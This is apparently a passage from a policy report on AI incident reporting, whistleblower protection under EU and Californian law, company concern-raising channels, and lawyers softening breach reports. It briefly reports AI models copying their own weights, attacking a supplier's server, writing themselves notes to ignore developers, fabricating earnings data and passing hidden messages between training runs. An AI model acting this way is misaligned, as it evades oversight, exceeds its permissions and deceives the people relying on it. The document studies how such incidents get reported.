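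Its proposal to pilot safe harbours most directly addresses the motive for filtering. A safe harbour protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions, in this case early and candid reporting. The AI Office could promise a company like OpenAI not to use a report as a ground for a fine, but it could not stop California from suing. A European safe harbour would therefore remove only part of the company's legal risk. It would also have to allow penalties for a company that reports promptly after ignoring clear warnings for months.

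Arnold and Llerena's article, published by the Institute for Law and AI, is mainly about US state law, though much of it also applies to the EU. They would require reports of incidents that are likely to change what governments or the public know about a risk. Model theft and loss of control would qualify even if nobody was harmed. They point out that the existing laws get the order wrong, because a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or increased a catastrophic risk until someone has investigated it.

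They also want agencies to have the power to write detailed rules and to investigate. To keep the burden reasonable, they would allow periodic reports on less urgent incidents, and a company still containing the damage could send a brief notice first and a fuller report later. Companies could sometimes combine and anonymise their reports. With periodic reports, it would matter less when a company became aware of an incident, since it would have to report on the period anyway, but the reports would arrive too late for an engineer who wants a model suspended immediately.

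Arnold and Llerena warn of a perverse incentive that resembles filtering. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no rule sets a minimum standard for those assessments, it benefits from looking less carefully. They would therefore combine reporting duties with minimum requirements for the assessments. The same reasoning applies to internal warnings. If a company has to report what its staff have flagged, it benefits when they flag nothing, unless it must also keep a channel open and show that people use it.

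## Whistleblower law and the AI Office's reporting channel

The Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), requires companies above a certain size to keep a channel open for staff to report breaches of certain EU rules, and forbids employers to punish them for reporting. Article 87 of the AI Act applies these rules to reports of infringements of the Act. The rules are binding, whereas the Code includes non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

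### When the protection began

Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, though some provisions, such as the duties of model providers, started earlier. The Digital Omnibus postponed many rules on high-risk systems but did not change the wording or date of Article 87, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act shows (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

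Providers of the most advanced models therefore had a duty to report serious incidents for a year before EU law expressly protected staff who revealed a provider's failure to report. The RubyGems activity and the Hugging Face breach both happened in that year. Someone who reports them now should still have protection, because Article 87 applies to "the reporting of infringements" and the report would come after the article began to apply. Someone who wrote to the AI Office in June, before that date, has a weaker case.

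The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, thinks such a person may have been protected all along. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. But the Directive covers product safety breaches only under the laws listed in its annex, and the AI Act is not among the acts that had amended the Directive by the end of 2024. Relying on a law that the annex does list, such as data protection law, would have been safer if the conduct also broke that law.

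Whistleblower protection also depends on national law, because a directive, unlike a regulation such as the AI Act, takes effect mainly through the laws that each member state passes. In a guide written before August 2026, Koivula and Koch, of the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, noted that member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. They also cited a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several of those laws, including in their protection against retaliation.

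If a country has not updated its law, an engineer there could argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation. Her employer could reply that the article only refers to a directive, which binds states and not companies. The engineer has the better argument, since otherwise Article 87 would have little effect until every parliament had acted, but she might have to make it in court after losing her job.

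### Who has protection, and what they must believe

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors or suppliers. It also protects anyone who helps them report, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for the report. An outside tester hired by a provider should therefore be protected too, although the provider only has to open its internal channel to its own workers.

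A whistleblower is protected only if she had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true when she reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. She remains protected if the information turns out to be wrong, but someone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties.

A whistleblower doesn't have to wait until a breach has happened. The Directive also covers reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur and "attempts to conceal such breaches". Under the last of these, if a company has to report an incident and a lawyer rewords an engineer's message to hide the incident, the engineer may be able to report the rewording itself.

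The definition of a breach also includes conduct that defeats the "object or the purpose" of the rules. Staff would therefore have a good case for reporting a company that deliberately delays bad news to postpone its reporting deadline, even if the wording of the rules allowed this.

### Channels, response times and going public

A company with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel, appoint an impartial person or department to follow up on reports, and keep the reporter's identity confidential. The reporter may also go to a national authority without telling her employer first. Each member state decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

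The company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do. If an engineer reports on 1 September and the company acknowledges it on 8 September, she should have an answer by 8 December. National authorities have similar deadlines but may take up to six months in justified cases.

The Directive's response periods would suit a corruption inquiry better than a report about a dangerous model. The Code requires a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days, but the Directive lets the company take about three months to answer the engineer who noticed it.

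Going public is harder. A person who does so keeps the Directive's protection in any of these situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and no appropriate action has followed in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
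- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

Koivula and Koch describe the first condition more broadly, as an internal or external report. But under Article 15 of the Directive, an internal report alone is not enough, no matter how long the company ignores it. An engineer whose model is copying itself to outside servers could rely on the danger to the public instead, but she would be risking her career on whether a court considered that danger "imminent".

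### Retaliation, and who has to prove it

The Directive prohibits "any form of retaliation", including threatened and attempted retaliation. Its list of examples is longer than the Code's and includes withholding a promotion, transferring duties, ostracism, blacklisting across an industry and sending someone for a psychiatric examination.

It also settles who has to prove why the company acted, which the Code leaves open. Suppose an engineer reports a breach in September and receives a poor evaluation in November. In court, she has to show only that she made the report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the evaluation was retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". A company with a careful record of her missed deadlines may be able to prove this, but one that started collecting complaints about her in October will probably find it difficult.

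Member states must provide for full compensation and for temporary relief while a case is pending. They must also penalise companies that hinder reporting or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers. An employee cannot sign these rights away, even by agreeing to take disputes to private arbitration.

### Whether an ordinary warning counts as a report

The Directive may not protect the engineer who wrote to the safety team that a model had copied part of its own weights. Her message described a danger and recommended suspending the model, but it did not suggest that the company was breaking the law. The Directive also requires internal reports to be made "in accordance with Article 7", which means through the company's reporting channels, and a safety team's inbox is not necessarily one of them. National law may offer broader protection. If it does not cover her message, a lawyer who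 rewords it is not altering a whistleblower's report.

If the engineer had used the official channel, the company would have had to keep a record of her report. When someone reports by telephone or in a meeting and the company writes up the conversation, it must let that person check, correct and sign the transcript or minutes. This helps prevent filtering, because the engineer could correct the minutes if a lawyer had written "an unexpected file transfer" in them.

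If a report reaches the wrong official at a public authority, that official must forward it promptly "without modification". Companies have no equivalent rule. The Directive also does not prevent a company's legal department from running the channel, provided that it is impartial, which is debatable when the same department defends the company against claims. The legal department could therefore keep the original report on file, as the law requires, while sending executives a milder summary. An auditor or the AI Office could still compare the two.

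### Risks that break no rule

The Directive, unlike the Code's non-retaliation indicator, protects only people who report breaches of the law. But a model can be dangerous even if its developer has not broken the law, and people who reveal that a company has broken a commitment in the Code are not automatically protected.

Article 55 narrows the gap by obliging providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If a researcher finds that a model can help people build a biological weapon and the company knows this but does nothing, she has reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. If the company has assessed the risk carefully and decided, against her advice, that it is acceptable, she may only have a disagreement. Her report would then rest on her belief that the assessment was so poor that it broke the law, and she may not have seen the whole assessment.

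Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This follows from the dispute over whether the Act applies to unreleased models. A researcher could point to the Commission's view that the duties cover a model's whole life, which should give her reasonable grounds even if a court later disagreed. Still, people who work on models that nobody outside the company has seen need certainty the most.

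### Trade secrets, confidentiality agreements and lawyers' papers

Many details that a whistleblower would want to report, such as how a company tests its models, may be trade secrets or covered by a confidentiality agreement. The Directive still protects her from liability for disclosing them if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and she can rely on this protection to seek dismissal of a lawsuit against her. It would cover disclosing an extract from a test log, but probably not a copy of the model's weights if the extract was enough to reveal the breach. It also does not cover obtaining the information through a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

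The Directive does not affect the rules on legal privilege. If the company's lawyers commissioned a memo on an incident, national law may treat it as privileged, and an employee who passes it on may lose the Directive's immunity. But privilege normally protects communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the employee could still report what she saw in the log.

### The AI Office's own channel

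In a 2024 survey of experts, conducted before Article 87 applied, several respondents wanted regulation to mandate whistleblower protection. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter still considered the existing protection limited. They asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel that would give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do.

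The European Commission launched the channel in November 2025. According to its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language and attach documents. They can also remain anonymous, including when they use a secure inbox to follow the progress of their report and answer questions.

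AIWI adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The AI Office has also committed to confirming receipt within seven days and giving feedback within three months by default, or six at most.

Most of what the chairs asked for now exists, at least on paper.

| The chairs' request | What exists now |
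|---|---|
| A dedicated channel | Yes, since November 2025 |
| Anonymous communication | Yes, through the secure inbox |
| The same response times as national channels | Largely, because the AI Office has committed itself to similar ones |
| The same options for going public | Uncertain |
| Clarity about trade secrets | The Directive's immunity should apply, but only to people the Directive covers |
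| Efforts to make the channel known | The Commission has a web page, and companies must tell staff how to report to EU bodies "where relevant" |

The uncertainty about going public comes from the Directive's wording. People who report to an EU body are protected "under the same conditions" as those who report to a national authority. But the deadlines after which they may go public bind national authorities, and the AI Office has only undertaken to meet similar ones. If the AI Office does not answer for six months, a researcher can probably go public and keep her protection, but this is not certain. Before the AI Office's channel opened, Koivula and Koch wrote that reporting to a national authority would probably give the strongest protection. They also noted that Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports about AI.

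For its first eight months, the channel offered confidentiality but little protection against retaliation by an employer. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a confidentiality agreement by reporting would have no legal protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026.

Anonymity protects a whistleblower best when many people could have sent the report. If only four people saw a test log and the AI Office then asks the company for it, the company can guess who sent the report. Whistleblowers who are identified keep any rights they have under the Directive, but for those without such rights, anonymity may be the only protection.

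The channel also accepts reports that the Directive does not protect. The Commission's invitation, which AIWI quotes, covers possible breaches of the Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Someone who reports a worrying but lawful practice could therefore find that the ban on retaliation does not cover her.

The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on the reports their authorities receive, if these are available centrally, but this duty does not cover reports to the AI Office. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies. It praises the channel's design and calls it the first of its kind in the world, but concedes that it cannot verify the safeguards in practice.

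### Staff in the United States

AIWI states that a California-based employee can use the AI Office's channel but does not receive the EU's protection against retaliation. According to Koivula and Koch, someone who works outside the EU under an EU employment contract is protected, regardless of citizenship. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and several other signatories are American, many of the people best placed to notice a problem with these companies' models lack protection.

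Some of them can rely on California's SB 53. Before the state adopted it, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. The law's whistleblower rules are stronger than the Directive's in some respects and much narrower in others.

| | Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 |
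|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| Whom they may tell | The company's channel, an authority or, under conditions, the public | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem |
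| Who has to prove what | The company must justify its action once the employee shows a report and a detriment | The employee must first show that the report contributed to the company's action; the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway |

SB 53 protects ordinary warnings better than the Directive does, because the employee only has to tell a superior. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal process, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The Directive does not guarantee that a report will reach the board. But SB 53 does not require the company to pass on the report in its original wording, so a lawyer could still summarise it.

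Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The bill would apply nationwide rather than in a single state.

### A wrongly classified near miss

In an invented case, a researcher in San Francisco works for a US company that has signed the Code. During a security test, one of the company's models attacked a supplier's server. The company concluded that the supplier's firewall had stopped the attack, so it classified the event as a near miss and did not report it. The researcher has read the logs and believes the model got through the firewall for 11 minutes and copied customers' passwords.

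If she is right, the event was probably a serious cybersecurity breach, and the company should have reported it to the AI Office within five days. It is disputed whether such a breach meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the Commission's guidelines for providers support her, which should be enough to give her reasonable grounds. Her case would be much weaker if the firewall had held and she objected only that the company had dismissed a near miss as a harmless anomaly. A near miss alone does not require a report, so she would have to argue that the company had neglected its duty to assess the risk.

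Even with the stronger case, the Directive does not protect her if she has an ordinary Californian contract. SB 53 covers her if assessing such incidents is part of her job, but stolen passwords may fall far short of a catastrophic risk. Failing to notify the AI Office does not violate SB 53 either. The AI Office is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists, so she would have to report even a catastrophic risk to someone else to qualify for protection.

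AIWI also mentions the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The programme may protect her if her information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. A single misclassified test is unlikely to show that. AIWI advises anyone considering this route to see a lawyer first.

She can still write anonymously to the AI Office, which can then demand the logs. If the company works out that she wrote and dismisses her, it will struggle to claim a healthy risk culture under the Code, but she cannot use that to get her job back. If a colleague in the Dublin office has an Irish contract and has read the same logs there, she would do better to let him send the report, because the Directive protects him.

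## What the companies have put in place

Most people would probably raise a concern inside their own company before writing to the AI Office. OpenAI's arrangements are the easiest to follow step by step, because it has published its staff policy and a summary of its Framework.

### A warning at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* of 12 January (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which are any good-faith concerns that the company's models, products or services could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch and new risks from a model's capabilities. The concern need not involve a breach of the law, so the policy would cover an engineer who warns that a model has copied its own weights, whereas the Whistleblower Directive might not.

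OpenAI prefers staff to raise concerns in ordinary discussions about research and launches. At any time, they can also go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which that team manages. The line accepts anonymous reports and lets the compliance team ask questions without learning who made the report.

Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or escalate it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. (The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards.)

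On paper, this route bypasses the legal department, which the policy lists as one of several places to report misconduct but not safety concerns. How much this helps depends on whom the compliance team answers to, which the policy does not specify. The policy also doesn't require compliance to pass on a warning in its original wording, so a compliance officer could soften "copied part of its own weights" to "an unexpected file transfer" just as easily as a lawyer could.

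OpenAI also handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no deadlines for safety concerns, and their review is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to determine whether "the right decision makers" are acting on "sufficient information". This is quite a good test for legal filtering, because a softened warning does not give decision makers sufficient information. But compliance can also close a case after executives have heard the full warning and rejected it.

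OpenAI's policy bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. However, its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which gives a manager an obvious defence for a poor evaluation. Staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company first. The EU appendix extends this to EU authorities, which should include the AI Office.

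OpenAI's policy treats leaking to the media as misconduct. Its EU appendix lists the situations in which the law may protect people who go public, but it describes one of them too broadly. It suggests that staff may go public if they reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and nobody took appropriate action in time. Under Article 15 of the Directive, an internal report alone is not enough. OpenAI could hardly discipline someone for following its own policy, but the Directive might not protect that person.

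Two other OpenAI rules affect the evidence of filtering. Failing to keep records under a legal hold is misconduct, which should deter people from deleting an awkward message once a lawsuit is likely. But taking documents outside OpenAI's IT system counts as theft unless the law protects it, so an engineer who wants to prove what she originally wrote must be careful about keeping her own copy.

### Who is responsible for the risk at OpenAI

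OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the company's EU Framework and also serves as its framework under California's SB 53. It names an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider in the EU and gives the subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk. The board receives material updates to the Framework, but the public text does not entitle it to see incident reports or warnings from staff. The full version at the AI Office may be more specific.

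According to passages of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company's leadership decides whether to accept the remaining risk and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision. These passages describe an advisory group and a board oversight committee, but not the independent risk executive that Measure 8.1 envisages.

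The legal department runs the process for changing the Framework, including deciding which updates are necessary. The summary mentions neither risk culture nor retaliation. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways to detect an incident, but does not describe how employees' concerns pass through compliance. If compliance left an engineer's warning unread for a month, the company might therefore not have to record this as a departure from its Framework.

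For models that OpenAI uses only internally, the summary covers risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, and only "in some cases". That should include agents that escape from a test environment, but not every danger from an unreleased model.

### How the other companies compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. The companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish these documents, so they are not necessarily the Frameworks that the Code requires. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which the researchers left out because Anthropic's older policy was more comprehensive.

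The table shows the findings for six companies and the status of Mistral, which had not yet published a framework. The last column gives the score for "speak-up culture", which covers how a company lets staff report concerns and protects them when they do.

| Company and document | Who decides on or owns the risk | What it offers staff who have concerns | Speak-up score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Anonymous reports to that officer; a route to the board for reports about the officer; a promised policy against retaliation | 90% |
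| Microsoft, frontier framework | Senior executives with delegated authority | Existing channels, with an anonymous option and protection from retaliation | 75% |
| xAI, risk management framework (August 2025) | Few details | Whistleblower protection, including for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | 75% |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | A whistleblower policy, but no commitment against retaliation | 25% |
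| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Little or nothing | 10% or lower |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A leadership team | Little or nothing | 10% or lower |
| Mistral | No published framework | No published framework | Not scored |

(The researchers count eight companies at 10% or lower, but they also list five higher scores, which leaves room for only seven.)

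Some of these texts have changed. Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment. Google DeepMind's previous version named three internal councils, but version 3.0 refers only to the unnamed governance function, so outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible. xAI's August 2025 text replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments from the February draft. Of the three companies, only Anthropic published extensive reasons for its changes.

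Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, bypassing the legal department. This route is narrower than OpenAI's, which accepts any good-faith safety concern. The officer also approves decisions to train and release models, so an engineer who thinks a release broke the policy may be reporting it to the person who approved it. Presumably for this reason, reports about the officer's own conduct can go to the board.

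Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored 0%. However, the researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's officer owns the risks or monitors the people who do. This matters under the Code because the presumption in Measure 8.1 requires a separate executive to monitor the risk owners.

Under Amazon's framework, if a model exceeds a critical threshold, the testing team's report goes to the executive in charge of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Legal counsel therefore receives the result at the same time as people who can act on it. The framework applies this only to test results, but the same approach would be useful for staff warnings.

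Meta refused to sign the Code, but its document scored 15% for governance as a whole, slightly above the 12% for Google DeepMind, which signed. The scores suggest that signing did not indicate better governance on paper. They show little about what signing has changed since, because most of the documents date from around the time companies were deciding whether to sign.

### What a score can and cannot show

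The researchers used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% and gave less credit for vague wording such as "may consider". The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The researchers adapted their standard from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores are not surprising.

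The governance results are harder to excuse, because setting up a reporting channel or a risk committee doesn't depend on unsolved research, and other companies have already written provisions that could be copied. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every point would have scored 75%.

Risk culture in the narrow sense was a separate criterion from speaking up, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on it. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for making risk part of engineers' daily work, interviewing them about early warning signs and holding safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for compulsory information security training and xAI for possibly surveying employees about future developments in AI. Both measures may be worthwhile, but neither shows whether engineers feel able to disagree with the head of research.

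All 12 companies scored 0% on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This result is more worrying for legal filtering. An external evaluator may depend on the company for access and future work, so a company without such a commitment could soften the evaluator's warnings just as it could soften internal ones.

The researchers acknowledge that their scores cover what a company has written in one document, not what it does. OpenAI, for example, scored 25% for speaking up. Its framework contained no promise against retaliation, but its separate staff policy of January 2026 bans retaliation outright. A company can also score well without keeping its commitments. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results.

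The scores also measure whether a process exists, not how well it works, so an unanswered hotline could earn the same credit as a working one. They depend partly on judgement, though several researchers reviewed each score and published their reasons. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that shares the top speak-up score with Anthropic.

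### Who decides whether an incident is reportable

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for public frameworks for reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find some related commitments. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard at the time, and Google DeepMind said it aimed to tell authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Neither commitment sets out how to report an incident that has already happened.

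OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with thresholds for escalation. It had also withdrawn a GPT-4o update worldwide after it made the model overly flattering.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework now fills part of the gap. Its response plan covers how staff detect an incident, judge its severity and investigate its cause. As part of the response, the company analyses whether it has to notify anyone. The public text does not specify who makes this decision, or whether anyone independent checks the incidents the company decides not to report.

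If an incident is reportable, OpenAI gathers information "from the investigation and remediation phase" and reports it by the deadline. The Code accepts an incomplete initial report, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline.

### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

Some incidents never enter a procedure of this kind because nobody classifies them as incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but saw the agents' posts on a German-language wiki as a research finding. The outlet accepts that the two cases differ, since only the breach had security consequences for someone else. But this classification can have the same effect as legal filtering, because a research finding has no reporting deadline and the people who handle it have no reason to hurry.

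OpenAI argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed one, the Code. Both have a point, because the Code sets clear deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a model can behave in alarming ways without causing one.

On 16 September 2026, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on concerning behaviour. The framework is voluntary and is about telling the public. As described by Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. A case then follows one of three tracks:

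- If it is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes a report within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI publishes within 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, publication takes longer. This generally applies to complex cases that involve third parties.

An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The framework favours disclosure even when an incident's importance is uncertain. This improves on a system that reacts only to harm, because an engineer does not have to prove that anything serious happened.

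The six reports cover a wide range of model behaviour. In one case, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 summaries with such instructions. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys and then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Models also used an internal software repository to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Few of these cases would clearly be serious incidents under the Code, so the AI Office might never have heard of them without these reports.

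The timing is less reassuring. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI may not have noticed that incident until much later, in which case the delay was in detection and faster reporting would not have helped.

The framework doesn't replace the duty to notify the AI Office, and its deadlines are too long to satisfy that duty. If an engineer flags a serious cybersecurity breach on a Wednesday, the Code's five-day deadline means the report to the AI Office is due the following Monday. The framework's public report is not due until Thursday of that week, even if the case is ready for disclosure and the six business days start immediately. A breach of another company's servers would probably go on the slowest track. Delaying publicity makes sense because the victim may need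 time to repair its systems before other attackers learn of the flaw, but this doesn't justify delaying a confidential notification.

Lawyers can still slow down publication, because security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations may delay the details, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice first. Fear that a claimant will quote the report is not an obligation, unlike a court order or a duty to protect personal data. If OpenAI keeps to this distinction, the framework gives its lawyers less room for filtering than in an ordinary review. However, the framework covers what the company publishes, and the engineer's original message may still reach executives only as a summary.

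### How the channels work in practice

OpenAI's handling of the wiki posts is one of the few known tests of its reporting channels. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that the company's leadership had known about the posts for weeks and kept them quiet while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. By that account, the news reached leadership and the delay came afterwards. A spokesperson said OpenAI's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The denial suggests the question had come up, but it is not evidence that the lawyers did anything wrong.

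Figures on how staff use the channels would be better evidence, but OpenAI's policy contains none. The company could publish them without revealing secrets. For example, it could report that staff raised 40 safety concerns in a year, that 12 reached the Safety Advisory Group and three the board committee, and that the median wait for an answer was nine days. (These numbers are invented.) A staff survey could also show whether the people who raised concerns thought decision-makers had understood them.

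Without such figures, outsiders rely heavily on what staff tell reporters. A leak does not necessarily mean that the internal channels failed. The two OpenAI employees whose emails the New York Times saw had reached top executives and received an answer. Compliance might have closed their case under the test in the Raising Concerns Policy, because the right people knew the objections and had made a decision. The case looks much worse under the Code's indicator, which is whether the company acts appropriately on reports, since the employees said that no new security measures followed.

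Staff may also go to the press because they lost an argument after a fair hearing, want to influence a new law or distrust a channel they have never tried. But leaking is a serious step at a company that treats it as misconduct, so someone who leaks probably believes the internal routes no longer help. To check this, a regulator would need to know whether the person used those routes, what answer they received and whether their concern reached the decision-makers unaltered.

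The absence of leaks shows even less, because staff may have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI soon dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Anthropic, alone among the 12 companies, promised in its 2025 policy not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Such a promise lets former employees say that they consider a model unsafe, but does not necessarily let them share the test logs that would prove it.

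## Data breaches investigated through lawyers

US companies have let lawyers run data breach investigations for years, so these investigations reveal more about what lawyers do to a technical report than company policies and leaks, which show little. A company that suspects hackers are in its network often calls a law firm first. The law firm then hires and supervises the forensic investigators, who work out how the hackers got in.

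### What lawyers ask investigators not to write

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects the investigations, drawing on 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022. The interviewees were 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others, including regulators, according to a companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023).

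The detailed findings on legal practice come from 23 of the lawyers. None of the 23 always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually helped draft it. One lawyer allowed no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. This real case closely resembles the invented example of the engineer whose warning became "an unexpected file transfer".

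Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements, the company makes three, and hackers later exploit one of the six weaknesses left unfixed, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Many lawyers therefore preferred to pass on recommendations orally. An investigator objected that nobody can read out 7,000 IP addresses, and that the person who hears the advice may soon leave the company.

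The company's engineers also learned less. Most lawyers limited strategic discussions to a few decision-makers, and the staff who knew the network best often had to leave a call once they had answered the questions. Without a report, IT managers found it harder to argue for a bigger security budget. Several lawyers were least likely to request a report when the company's security had been very poor, which is when the company had the most to learn from one.

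Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common these practices are or prove what causes them. The interviewees also have commercial interests, since investigators are paid to write reports and lawyers are paid to keep information confidential. But the lawyers also described these practices, so the findings are hard to dismiss as investigators' complaints.

### The Capital One ruling

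US law offers two main ways to keep a breach report from claimants. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so claimants can often obtain the server logs even when they cannot obtain the report.

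In 2019, a hacker stole the personal data of 100 million customers of the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with such incidents. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and four days later the three signed an agreement under which Mandiant would do the same kind of work at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm, and the report then went to the bank's board, financial regulators, outside auditor and dozens of employees.

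Customers sued and demanded the report. The 2020 order, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, asked two questions about work-product protection:

- Was litigation a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report? Nobody disputed that it was.
- Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation? Capital One could not show otherwise, because Mandiant's tasks had hardly changed.

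The bank therefore had to hand over the report. The court also treated the report's wide distribution as evidence that it served a business purpose. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to limit how many engineers read such reports, because sharing them more widely may weaken their protection.

Lawyers reacted strongly to the ruling. One told the researchers that the share of cases producing a written report had fallen from about 75% before the ruling to less than 25%. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Capital One Loses Bid to Shield Post-Breach Report from Consumer Plaintiffs* reports that Capital One had warned that companies would have to either stop keeping an investigator on retainer or hire an unfamiliar one after a breach.

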